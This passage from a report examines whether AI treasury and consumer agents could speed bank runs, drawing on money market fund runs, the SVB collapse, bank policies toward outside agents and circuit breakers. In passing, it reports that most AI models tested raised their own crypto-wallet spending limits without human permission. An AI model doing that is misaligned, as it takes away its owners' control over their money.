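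### Money market funds in 2008 and 2020

Money market funds show even more clearly that professional cash managers leave first, because records separate their money from households' money day by day.

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, went bankrupt on September 15, 2008. The next day, a prime money market fund that owned Lehman's debt announced that its shares were worth less than the $1 investors expected. *Runs on Money Market Funds* (Schmidt, Timmermann and Wermers, 2014) reports that institutions withdrew more than 10% of their money from prime funds on September 17 alone, and about $400 billion within two weeks. Many of the funds they left held little or no Lehman debt. Households withdrew far less, and their withdrawals peaked a day later.

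Schmidt and colleagues found that the largest institutions withdrew much more than smaller ones in the same fund. They compared share classes that own the same portfolio, so a choice of riskier funds can't explain the gap. During the week of Lehman's failure, classes with annual fees below 0.15%, which accept only the largest investors, had extra outflows equal to about 35% of their assets. These investors had the most to lose and probably the most staff to watch for trouble.

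Large investors also paid attention to one another and to the fund's other investors. In an empirical example of strategic complementarity, they withdrew more after smaller institutions had withdrawn, particularly when those institutions owned a large share of the fund.

Prime funds suffered another run in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. *Sophisticated and Unsophisticated Runs* (Cipriani and La Spada, 2020) reports that at the run's height, institutions had withdrawn 32% of their money and households 11%. Investors feared losing access to their cash. The credit quality of the funds' assets was not an obvious concern this time, as *Investor size, liquidity and prime money market fund stress* points out.

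Institutions withdrew most from funds whose easily sold assets had fallen close to the level at which the fund could restrict withdrawals. Households seem to have ignored how close a fund was to that level. They left when institutions were pulling money from other funds run by the same company. By the definitions used here, the institutions' behavior was mostly a correlated response to published figures, while the households' was closer to herding. A treasury agent that checks a fund's liquidity every day would behave like an institution, even if its owner is a small firm that used to behave like a household.

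Investors also left prime funds more readily when they could easily move their money elsewhere. Most moved into safer government funds at the same company. If government funds made up 10 percentage points more of a company's range, its prime funds lost about 6 percentage points more over the 20 days of the run.

### A digital dollar with cash in a failed bank

A depositor can suffer a run of its own. Circle issues the stablecoin USDC, a digital token it promises to redeem for one dollar. It had $3.3 billion of its cash in Silicon Valley Bank, about 2% of the bank's deposits. Once the bank closed, USDC holders had a reason to redeem before everyone else, and the coin briefly traded below a dollar.

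A simplified example shows why a fairly small exposure was enough to cause a run. An issuer has sold 100 million coins and holds $92 million in Treasury bills and $8 million in a bank that has just closed. If the $8 million is lost and everybody waits, each coin is worth 92 cents. If people redeem at full value, holders get a dollar each for the first 92 million coins and nothing for the last 8 million. Holders therefore have a reason to redeem early even if they don't expect the $8 million to be lost. In the actual run, the government removed that reason on Sunday by guaranteeing the bank's deposits.

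The coin traded throughout the weekend, while Circle had to wait for banks to open before it could move large sums of dollars. Holders who wanted to sell before then had to accept whatever price other investors offered. A company that keeps cash in stablecoins therefore depends on the issuer's banks as well as its own, and its treasury agent would need to watch both.

### Treasury rules that make exits coincide

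The simplest rule that can make companies leave a bank together is a minimum credit rating, like the one that made the manufacturer's agent withdraw in the earlier example. A company can also lower its deposit limit for a bank in steps as the bank's rating falls. For example, a policy might allow $50 million at a bank rated A or higher, $20 million at one rated BBB, and nothing at one rated lower. If 200 companies with this policy each have $40 million at an A-rated bank, a downgrade to BBB requires each to withdraw $20 million, or $4 billion in total.

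Other limits can change every day. Suppose a company caps its deposit at 1% of the bank's stock market value. When the bank is worth $10 billion, the company can keep $100 million there. If the shares fall 60%, the cap drops to $40 million, and a company with $90 million on deposit has to withdraw $50 million. This resembles the portfolio insurance of 1987, except that the withdrawals take funding from the bank itself and may push its shares down again.

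A board may also cap a company's total cash above the insurance limit, or allow it to be held only at a few very large banks. These policies rarely cause mass withdrawals on an ordinary day, but they can after another bank fails, when many boards review their policies in the same week and order their treasurers to comply immediately.

It is hard to tell how much such rules contributed in 2023. Silicon Valley Bank's ratings had been stable since 2015, so depositors following a rule based only on the current rating would have stayed until the agencies downgraded the bank. But the Federal Reserve lists the prospect of a downgrade among the likely triggers of the run, and a treasurer who expects to have to withdraw next week may well withdraw today. Payment records can't settle the question because they don't show which customers sent the money or why.

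### Has digital banking made deposits quicker to leave?

The table, based on the St. Louis Fed's comparison, suggests a dramatic acceleration since 1984.

| Bank | Start of run | Share of deposits insured | Deposits lost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 15% | 30% | 10 days |
| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 74% | 10.1% | 16 days |
| Wachovia | September 2008 | 61% | 4.4% | 19 days |
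| Silvergate | Late 2022 | 11% | 52% | Possibly 7 days or less |
| Silicon Valley Bank | March 2023 | 6% | 25%, with 62% more expected | 1 day, plus the next |
| Signature | March 2023 | 10% | 20%, with 9% more expected | 1 day, plus the next |
| First Republic | March 2023 | 32% | 57% | About 7 to 14 days |

(For Continental Illinois, the 30% refers to all its funding.)

According to the St. Louis Fed's analysis, better technology is not enough to explain why some bank runs were much faster than others. Large companies could already withdraw money electronically in the late 1970s. During the run on Continental Illinois, the bank's lobby stayed calm while withdrawal orders arrived in the wire room. Even paper checks took slightly less than two days to process on average. Online banking and smartphones have probably saved households and small businesses a few hours, or a day or two at most,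 which doesn't explain why one bank lost 30% of its deposits in ten days and another lost 25% in one.

Between the run on Continental and the more recent runs, depositors changed more than technology did. Continental's corporate customers came from many industries. Silicon Valley Bank's customers had investors in common, and crypto companies made up a large share of depositors at Silvergate and Signature. The crypto companies paid one another instantly on the banks' own networks, so they were used to moving money fast and could notice when a trading partner stopped using the network. If many companies used the same AI model, it could connect them in a similar way, even if they had no investors or trading partners in common.

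Banks with fewer branches and more spending on information technology lost more deposits in the first quarter of 2023, according to a study by Benmelech, Yang and Zator that Cipriani and colleagues summarise. But digital banks may attract customers who were already more likely to leave, in which case the technology didn't cause the withdrawals. Krogstrup and colleagues put more weight on technology and expect instant payments to make transfers even faster. Still, households didn't run in March 2023, when almost anyone could bank by phone, which suggests that depositors also need a reason to leave. Most households' deposits were insured.

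### What a treasury agent would change

Agents may have their biggest effect on depositors who don't currently watch their banks closely. The example bank from the start of the report has $100 million of deposits and fails if it loses more than $34 million. Suppose ten large companies hold $30 million of these deposits and watch the bank closely, while several hundred smaller firms have $15 million of uninsured money there and don't. If only the large companies leave, the bank survives. If agents alert the smaller firms and those firms leave too, withdrawals reach $45 million and the bank fails, even if the agents are no faster than the large companies' treasurers.

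Agents would also examine banks that people overlook. Many banks with worse figures than the 22 that suffered runs in March 2023 kept their deposits, perhaps because nobody was looking. An agent could read the regulatory filings of every bank in the country each quarter. If many companies used the same agent, its risk scores would work something like a share price for banks without traded shares. Weak banks that now escape notice would probably suffer more runs, and sound banks whose shares have fallen for other reasons might suffer fewer.

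AI agents would also make it easier for depositors to leave a bank. On Friday, March 10, money from the affected banks went mostly to the largest banks, probably because big depositors already had accounts there. A smaller company with only one bank would have had to open an account elsewhere first. Krogstrup and colleagues think identity checks may not stop an AI tool from opening one for a customer who has uploaded the documents. Money market funds' experience in 2020 suggests that such convenience makes runs larger.

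Vendors of these agents could learn about a run early. In March 2023, the largest banks saw which banks were losing deposits, and on the Monday they sent those banks about 30% less by value than usual. A vendor that moved cash for thousands of companies would see similar information. If its agents were allowed to use it, they could respond to other customers' withdrawals before these became public.

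Agents would speed up some runs much more than others. At Silicon Valley Bank, agents could have read Wednesday's announcement within seconds and had their transfers ready for Thursday morning. But people were already on course to empty the bank by Friday, so agents could have brought the failure forward by about a day. First Republic lost 14% of its deposits on the first day, 23% on the next business day and another 20% over the rest of its run. Agents could have shortened that run much more, leaving the bank less time to arrange borrowing.

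### What an agent would not change

An AI agent would have the same motive as a treasurer to withdraw money from a bank that might fail. Suppose a company has $10 million in such a bank, which pays half a percentage point more interest than a safe one. Staying another week earns about $960 extra. If a failure would cost the company 10% of its deposit, or $1 million, staying is worthwhile only if the chance of failure that week is below about 1 in 1,000. Even treasurers who have never done this calculation know they would be blamed far more for a missed payroll than credited for the extra $960.

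Agents would still depend on payment systems. Fedwire, the main system for large transfers between US banks, closes for the weekend. In March 2023, the closure gave officials from Friday evening until Monday to decide what to do about the remaining depositors. An agent that spotted trouble on a Saturday could use instant-payment systems, which run around the clock but cap the size of each payment. Higher caps would let agents move more money over a weekend, leaving officials less time to decide.

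Some banks also lend on the condition that the borrower keeps its main accounts with them. Moving the money would breach the agreement and could allow the bank to demand repayment. An agent instructed to respect the company's contracts would have to leave the money in place or ask a person for permission to move it. The condition is most effective when the loan is large compared with the deposit. A start-up with a $2 million loan and $20 million in the bank could repay the loan from the money it withdrew, so a capable agent would probably recommend withdrawing anyway.

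## What AI agents in finance are allowed to do today

An agent can speed up a run only if it is allowed to move money without waiting for a person. As of late 2026, several of the largest US banks don't let outside agents do this with customer accounts, and generative AI seldom trades on its own. But some companies let agents invest their spare cash, and large corporate balances are mostly uninsured.

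### How many companies let agents move cash

Close to 7% of chief financial officers at large US companies have agentic AI in live finance work, and another 5% are running pilots, according to a PYMNTS survey. Finance work includes chasing unpaid invoices, so the share whose agents can move cash is probably smaller. PYMNTS also reports that 70% of firms in another survey use at least one AI tool to manage cash flow, but that could include programs that only predict late payments. J.P. Morgan cites a survey, reported by Bloomberg in February 2026, in which half of large global companies had no AI in their treasury departments.

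At an average bank, agents controlling 7% of companies' uninsured deposits wouldn't matter much. The example bank from the start of the report has $100 million of deposits and fails if it loses more than $34 million. If $45 million of its deposits are uninsured and belong to companies, agents that control 7% of that amount can withdraw about $3 million. Even if every pilot became permanent, agents could withdraw only $5.4 million.

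But adoption could be well above the national average at a bank whose customers all resemble one another, as Silicon Valley Bank's did. If one vendor sold mainly to start-ups, its agents could control a third of the deposits at such a bank while national adoption was still below 10%.

Companies selling treasury agents are easier to find than companies using them. PYMNTS names Oracle and SAP among the suppliers bringing them to market. It also describes Bea, an agent that the payments company Bottomline planned to release, mainly as a way for treasury staff to work with financial data in ordinary language. That use doesn't require permission to move money. JPMorgan Chase had already built predictions into its cash management, and PYMNTS says the next step is to let those predictions trigger transfers. The article doesn't name any company that lets an agent trigger transfers, or give an amount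 above which a person must approve one.

J.P. Morgan's essay relies on a fictional example and doesn't name any users either. It says nobody has yet built treasury agents that negotiate payment terms with each other. The evidence of actual use is therefore mostly survey percentages, and the details of what agents may do come from descriptions of how the products are meant to work.

### Limits that would not stop a withdrawal

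The agents that PYMNTS describes are allowed to sweep only balances above a set threshold, and only into short-term, low-risk investments. They refer larger moves to a person. Companies test the system alongside their manual process before they rely on it, and involve their audit and compliance teams early.

These are sensible protections against bad investments and software errors, but most would do little to slow a run. For example, a rule that allows only low-risk investments doesn't limit withdrawals from any particular bank, so in a scare it would still permit moving cash from a shaky bank to a government money market fund.

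A cash buffer limits the agent more, but the manufacturer's agent in the earlier example could still invest $48 million of the company's $80 million, or 60%. If every depositor at the example bank let an agent invest the same share of its cash, the agents could withdraw $60 million, more than the $34 million the bank can lose.

An approval threshold restricts an agent more if it applies to the day's total than if it applies to each transfer. Suppose a company has $50 million in a bank and requires approval above $5 million. With a per-transfer limit, the agent can empty the account without approval by making ten transfers in quick succession. With a daily limit, emptying it takes ten days, far longer than Silicon Valley Bank's customers had in March 2023. The treasurer can approve moving the rest sooner, and probably would in a real scare. Human approval therefore slows a run mainly when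 the treasurer has doubts or is asleep.

Messy data probably limits treasury agents more than these rules do. J.P. Morgan describes a multinational with 200 bank accounts in 40 countries, for which even getting an up-to-date total of its cash is a major engineering project. An agent needs data from all the accounts to decide safely how much to take out of one. But companies have good reasons unrelated to runs to fix their data, such as earning more interest, so messy data is unlikely to protect banks for long.

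J.P. Morgan also expects companies to write their treasury rules, including the triggers for sweeps, as code that they can test and audit. Supervisors might then be able to learn in advance what would make a company withdraw its money. But if many companies accepted the same template from their vendor, they could also end up withdrawing under more similar conditions.

### How little generative AI trades on its own

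The highest adoption figure comes from a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, which found that 52% of finance firms already use agentic AI. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports the figure without the survey's definition of an agent, and adds that many current applications are in lower-risk areas. A bank whose one agent sorts customer complaints might count the same as a fund whose agent runs its portfolio, so the figure can't be used to work out how many firms let an agent place orders.

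Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr said on November 16, 2026, in *Some Potential Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). This is a regulator's judgement rather than a count, but it is compatible with the Cambridge figure if most firms use agents for office work.

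Even if few language models trade autonomously, people don't necessarily place most orders. Fixed-rule software has traded on its own for decades, including in the crashes of 1987 and 2010. A language model can influence such software without authority to trade, for example by scoring the tone of news for a program that sells when the score falls below a set level. If many funds bought scores from similar models, their conventional programs could sell together, and a survey limited to autonomous language-model traders would not capture that risk.

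Some LLM agents trade with their owners' money. The crypto agents described earlier did so on users' instructions, and the brokerage agent from Public moves customers' cash between investments. These agents handle little money compared with the funds and banks that dominate trading, so if they all made a mistake, it would probably affect their customers more than the market.

Official concern about AI in finance has grown faster than the evidence of its use. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed for its November 2026 stability report named AI as a salient risk. The worries it lists are cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies and a fall in AI earnings that drags down share prices, all of which could happen without AI agents placing trades.

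### Concentration among suppliers

When agents run on fewer models, a single mistake is more likely to affect many agents. Barr warned that traders might rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data. Boris Vujčić, vice president of the European Central Bank, pointed out that financial institutions depend on a few technology vendors for critical services. In slides for the European Systemic Risk Board, the economist Leonardo Gambacorta argues that concentration in the AI supply chain makes behaviour more uniform.

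These warnings are plausible, but they don't include market shares. To judge the risk of a run, a supervisor would need to know how much of the money at each bank depends on the same model, as in the example with ninety depositors, and whether the agents using that model can withdraw without approval. A vendor's share of all finance firms would be the wrong measure, because a model with 10% of the national market could put one bank at risk without affecting another.

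Agents that depend on the same cloud provider might all stop at once if it fails, which is a different danger from a shared model making them act together. Agents that stop can't withdraw deposits, so an outage wouldn't directly cause a bank run, but companies could miss payments they had left to an agent. In markets, an outage could remove buyers all at once, as the simultaneous pauses did in 2010. Using several models wouldn't help if they all ran in the same data centres.

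### Why banks turn agents away

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an AI assistant that can make transactions for consumers through Link, Stripe's digital wallet. Shares in JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo fell more than 3% within days because investors worried that Muse could help customers find cheaper alternatives, according to International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026).

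Apollo's *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* warned that Muse and similar assistants could soon move household cash automatically from checking accounts, which pay 0.1% on average, to accounts that pay 3.3% to 5.0%. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026) reports that customers keep about $1.6 trillion in interest-free accounts at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo alone. At 3.3%, that money would earn about $53 billion a year. Customers couldn't move all of it because they need some to pay bills, but the sum helps explain why banks take such agents seriously.

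Customers who move their deposits for a better rate aren't running in the usual sense, despite Apollo's title, because each gains by moving regardless of what the others do, and none needs to get out first. Such withdrawals can still weaken a bank. If it loses $5 billion of interest-free deposits and replaces them with borrowing at 4%, its costs rise by $200 million a year. If it can't borrow and has to sell bonds at a loss, its uninsured depositors may have a reason to run.

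A customer who authorises an agent to look for higher interest might also have made a faster bank run possible, perhaps without realising it. The agent would already have a second account, access to both banks and permission to transfer money. With just one more instruction, such as "avoid risky banks", it could use the same access in a crisis.

In October, JPMorgan, Citigroup, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab all said within a week that outside AI agents can't move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), from the Chinese news service Cailian Press (财联社), gives more detail on their rules. The table combines the two accounts.

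| Firm | Rule for outside agents | What the firm is doing itself |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No uncontrolled access to its systems | Building Smart Cash, its own cash sweep |
| Citigroup | No logging in to customer accounts or transacting on its digital platform | – |
| Bank of America | A person should take part in authorising money to leave | Writing liability rules with agent developers |
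| Charles Schwab | No unauthorised logins; a planned channel will show balances and research but not allow transfers | Introducing its own AI assistant, Charley |

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned of "rogue agents" and said that customers who let an outside agent into their accounts must take responsibility for that decision. Security is a real problem, but banks also benefit commercially when customers use the bank's own agent, which can offer them better interest without sending the money to a competitor. A bank seems unlikely to design that agent to recommend leaving when the bank itself looks weak.

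### Agents that banks can't identify

A ban on agents works only if the bank can recognise them. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026), two industry leaders warn that banks' fraud and identity controls weren't built for software acting as the customer. An agent with the customer's password may look like the customer to the bank, and the customer may have given it the password willingly.

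On October 22, PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) relayed reports that major US banks were detecting and deleting outside agents acting in customer accounts. Fed Governor Barr confirmed the problem in November, saying that major banks, which he didn't name, had found agents trying to act in retail accounts (Charles, 2026, *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*). The banks couldn't verify that the agents were authentic, had the customer's consent or were following the customer's instructions.

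Schwab blocks Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS. That is a tiny number for a firm with $13.3 trillion in client assets, although it excludes any agents Schwab doesn't detect. Reports of attempts show that agents can sometimes reach a customer's account, but not that they could move enough money to endanger a bank.

Barr went further, warning that agents could detect differences in interest rates or signs of instability and move funds on their own, causing runs that "unfold in minutes". Household agents couldn't do this without much more access than these banks now allow. Companies are closer to giving agents such access, because treasury software can connect through channels that banks have opened. When an agent starts a transaction, bank platforms enforce approvals and keep a record, according to J.P. Morgan. A bank can recognise an agent that uses such a channel, but it can't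 stop a company from authorising the agent to withdraw the company's money.

### The case that frictions will hold

Experts consulted by American Banker, a trade publication, thought that runs driven by AI agents were possible but unlikely. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) cites technical hurdles and depositor inertia as the obstacles to Muse or another agent sweeping all consumers' deposits out of their banks any time soon. But a bank can fail without losing all its deposits. The example bank fails after losing about a third, and Silicon Valley Bank's customers had tried to withdraw only a quarter by the end of the first day of its run.

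Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called the worry completely overblown, according to Cailian Press (财联社). He said that higher-rate accounts have existed for years and that customers can switch online quickly. If people leave money at 0.1% when moving it would take only minutes, the effort probably isn't what stops them. Some may value keeping their accounts in one place, and others may never think about it. People who haven't opened a higher-rate account may not set up an agent either.

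Deposit insurance gives most households another reason to stay with their bank. An agent that understood the rules would have no reason to move fully insured balances just because a bank looked weak. It might still move them to earn more interest, but that is less urgent. Insurance does much less to keep company money in a bank. The arguments from Scharf and American Banker's experts are not about company treasurers, who already watch their cash closely.

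Banks also hope that relationships will keep customers. PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Plans to Beat AI Disruptors at Their Own Game* (2026) describes one bank's plan to counter cash-optimising agents by offering the same services and relying on its relationships with customers. This could work well in ordinary times, when a customer might accept slightly less interest to deal with one bank. It is less likely to work when an uninsured depositor thinks the bank may fail within days, because a good relationship doesn't guarantee the deposit.

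Uncertainty about liability also limits what agents are allowed to do. No federal law comprehensively settles how liability is divided among developers, firms and users when an agent loses money. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI developers should be responsible for their products. If developers are liable, they will probably give agents less freedom to move large sums. If customers bear the losses instead, as Dimon suggests, developers will have less reason to be cautious.

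### Agents built to remove the frictions

Against these arguments, companies are building agents to overcome inertia. Mukherjee (2026), in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money*, argues that lenders can no longer profit from it. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, concedes that Apollo's economist may be premature, but "not that premature". Scharf is right that customers can already switch in minutes, but they have to think of it every time rates change, whereas an agent needs permission only once and can then keep checking.

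Technical limits may also be weaker than they look, depending on who enforces them. Charles reports that nine out of ten AI models were able to raise their own spending limits on cryptocurrency wallets from Circle, the issuer of USDC, without human permission. A limit in a bank's own payment system should be much harder for an agent to change, because the agent doesn't control that system.

Agents can also make payments outside the banks' systems. They have carried out more than 138 million transactions through x402, a payment protocol from the crypto company Coinbase, according to Charles. That count doesn't show how much money moved, and many small purchases wouldn't threaten a bank, but the protocol gives developers experience with payments that don't wait for a person. J.P. Morgan describes treasury software, launched in April 2026, that lets companies manage stablecoins alongside ordinary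 cash. These systems can't empty an account that the bank has locked, because the bank would still have to release the money first. Once the money was out, an agent could use them to keep moving it over a weekend.

Human approval is the friction most likely to remain for households, because customers want it too. PYMNTS found that consumers want an agent to ask before it completes a purchase, even though 37% of the heaviest AI users already treat AI as their main tool for managing money. But Bank of England Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden, speaking about finance more generally, said that relying on a person to oversee every agent action was unlikely to be realistic, Banking Exchange reports.

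Withdrawals can also speed up even when a person has to approve them. A customer who never reads about banks might get a warning that their bank looks risky, with a button to move $40,000 elsewhere. The customer could refuse, but would no longer have to notice the problem, find another account or arrange the transfer. If millions of customers got that warning in the same hour, each could guess that others had too, and even those who trusted their bank might press the button.

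## What trading halts and withdrawal limits did when they were used

Exchanges, funds and banks already have trading halts and withdrawal limits for times when too many people want out at once, and proposals for AI agents borrow from them. Some of these measures have worked well, but others gave investors a reason to leave sooner, mostly when investors could see a limit coming and stood to lose something if it took effect before they got out.

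### How the US market-wide circuit breaker works

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move by a set amount. The main US one compares the S&P 500 with its previous close, second by second. A fall of 7% stops trading in all US shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

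Exchanges set the thresholds for market-wide trading halts by trial and error, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by US exchanges with advice from large trading firms. The first version, from 1988, used falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which then equalled 12% and 19%. Exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in 1997, but share prices had risen so much that 350 points was a fall of only 4.5% when the rule first halted trading, on October 27, 1997. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. and resumed at 3:06. Within 24 minutes of resuming, the Dow fell another 200 points, which closed the market for the day. The consensus afterwards was that the rule may have added to the selling, because the second threshold was so close and reaching it would prevent everyone from trading until the next morning.

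In 1998, exchanges moved the thresholds for halting trading to 10%, 20% and 30%. These proved too wide when the Dow fell about 9% in the May 2010 crash without triggering a halt. The current levels date from 2012, and the SEC made them permanent in March 2022 in its order *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing*.

Halting a whole market still takes some manual work. In March 2020, each halt covered more than 9,000 securities and about 900,000 options series. Staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where index futures trade, learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 futures contracts in the meantime.

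### Limits on single shares and single firms

US exchanges also limit how fast a single share's price can move. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), trades must stay within a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either side for most large companies and 10% for most others. If a large company's shares have averaged $25, they can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest price any seller will accept drops to $23.75, trading pauses for five minutes unless traders fill or cancel the orders at that price within 15 seconds. Prices reached the edge of a band 97,195 times in 2025, and trading paused in 10,763 of those cases, about 43 per trading day.

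Because the band follows the average, a sudden drop triggers a pause but a steady decline does not. A share that loses 1% a minute stays within about 4% of its reference price and never triggers a pause, even though it loses 26% in half an hour.

In a general panic, these pauses can make trading harder. More than 28% of the shares listed on the two main US exchanges were paused at least once in March 2020, compared with 1.4% in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. Moise (2023) concludes that the pauses interfered with trading and fragmented the market. Arbitrage can't keep an index fund's price in line with the shares it holds while some of those shares aren't trading.

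The SEC's market access rule of 2010 requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange and to block any that look like errors or exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The European Union also requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that cancels all their outstanding orders at once. These controls work better against errors than against runs. Effective limits could have prevented the loss at the broker Knight Capital in August 2012, when faulty software sent millions of unintended orders and cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. But if 200 firms sell at the same moment and each stays within its own limits, no firm's controls will detect a problem. Kill switches can also remove buyers from a falling market, as trading firms' automatic pauses did in 2010.

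### The five-second pause of 2010

The trading halt with the best reputation was a five-second pause in E-mini futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange in 2010. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the exchange's software checks for these chains. At the time, it paused trading if filling the orders would have moved the price by more than six index points, roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders could add, change or cancel orders, and trading then restarted with an auction like the one that opens each day.

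On May 6, 2010, the pause began at 2:45:28 p.m., when hardly any buyers were left, and futures stopped falling once trading resumed. CME Group, which owns the exchange, later testified that share prices, which had no such pause, kept falling steeply when futures stopped. The comparison is useful evidence, but CME had an interest in crediting its own software, and the share market had other problems that afternoon. According to FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting*, the regulator's staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but traders offered to buy or sell far fewer contracts than before.

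The pause's design probably helped. Other traders' stop-loss orders don't appear in the public order book, so nobody could tell exactly when a pause was close, and being stuck for five seconds would have done traders almost no harm. They therefore had no reason to rush out of the market before a pause. Five seconds was also a long time for the software that dominated trading in 2010, but an LLM agent might need longer just to read the news and decide whether to buy.

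### Four halts in March 2020

The market-wide breaker took effect four times in ten days as Covid-19 spread.

| Date in 2020 | Time of the 7% halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The halts didn't end the falls, and on three of the four days the market closed below its level at the halt. The MWCB Working Group still concluded that the halts calmed trading and did no harm. Second-to-second price swings shrank after each reopening, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end. Overall, more shares were then paused for rising too fast than for falling too fast. But prices usually swing most just after the market opens, and three of the halts came within six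 minutes of that, so some of this calm would have come without the halts.

Academic studies partly agree. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, published by the exchanges' trade association, finds that selling pressure eased and trading costs fell after the halts, and that market-wide halts relieved the pressure more than pauses in single shares did. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading resumed. Trading volume rose too, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. That last result matters most for a fire sale, because the halts seem to have given buyers time to arrive.

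Gillet, Ligot and Veryzhenko (2024), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality in High Frequency Markets*, found that slower traders used halts to step in and reverse the trend. High-frequency traders stopped acting as market makers and traded more aggressively in the direction prices were already moving. A halt may therefore work only if some investors are slow enough to need the time and disagree with the sellers. Fewer investors would meet both conditions if they all handed their trading to fast AI agents built on similar models.

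### China's four-day experiment

China's stock exchanges introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Prices hit both thresholds on January 4, the first trading day of the year, and again on January 7, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise prices, delayed their adjustment to news and added to volatility and speculation.

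The Chinese rule resembled the US rule that had gone wrong in 1997. In both, the second threshold was only two or three percentage points below the first, and crossing it ended the day's trading. Anyone who still held shares after the first halt had good reason to sell straight away.

Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to pull the price toward it. Suppose a fund has to repay a lender $10 million by the end of the day, and shares are down 6% in a market that closes when they fall 7%. The fund might normally wait for a better price. But it would default if the market closed before it raised the money, so it sells now. Its sale pushes the decline closer to 7%, which makes waiting riskier for the next fund.

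In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modeled how a market behaves as prices approach the threshold for a trading halt, and found support for the model in market data. Near the threshold, volatility rises drastically, trading jumps and a halt becomes more likely. MIT Sloan reports that prices in the model are generally lower with a circuit breaker than without one.

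### Does the US breaker pull prices down?

The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It pointed out that the S&P 500 fell no more than 6.07% on March 11, 2020, and that on the halt days it fell well past 7% without reaching 13%. This evidence is thin because March 11 is a single day, and the 7% halt can happen only once a day, so price moves after it show little about whether the threshold drew prices down. On March 9, 12 and 16, overnight futures had already fallen to their own limit, and the halt came almost as soon as shares opened. March 18 was the only halt day on which the market fell toward the threshold slowly, over about two hours.

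*Circuit breakers and market quality* provides more direct evidence, finding that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy looked at the same days and thought that the market fell faster as it neared the halt threshold. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studies shares that hit their maximum permitted price during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of that maximum on their prices grew six-fold once the market index was within 3% of a halt. But the study covers only a small group of shares, and they were rising, so it provides little evidence about panic selling.

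The length of the halt may explain much of the disagreement. A 15-minute stop only inconveniences most investors, but a halt for the rest of the day can make them miss a payment. That would fit both the weak effect at 7% in the United States and the rush in China. It would also make 20% the dangerous US threshold, but the market has never come near it under the current rules, so there is no data to test this. *Circuit breakers and market runs* also warns that badly calibrated breakers can cause the runs they are meant to contain. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests tying halts to volatility instead of a price level, which weakens the magnet effect in its model.

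### A halt in the laboratory

Researchers can run the same market with and without a halt in an experiment, which they can't do in real markets. *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers* (Magnani and Munro, 2018) describes an experiment in which each participant held one asset and could sell it once, at any time. In the good case, the asset eventually paid its full value. In the bad case, a shock forced everyone still holding an asset to sell, at prices that fell with each sale. Public signals gradually indicated which case was true. The group did best if everyone waited, but each person could get a better price by selling before the others.

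When signals were accurate, halts left participants better off and didn't change when they sold. But when signals were noisy, participants in some sessions sold earlier because a halt was possible, and halts left them worse off.

How much a halt helps depends heavily on the accuracy of the signals that arrive during it. Suppose the good and bad cases start out equally likely. If each signal is right 54% of the time, receiving nine more bad signals than good ones raises the probability of the bad case to about 80%. If each is right only 51% of the time, reaching that probability takes 35 more bad signals than good ones. A halt of fixed length might therefore settle the question at 54% accuracy but would barely change anyone's mind at 51%. A forged announcement is easy to check in 15 minutes, so a halt could help a great deal against the false headlines that fooled LLM traders in experiments.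 A rumour about hidden loan losses could take weeks to check.

### The gate that no fund closed

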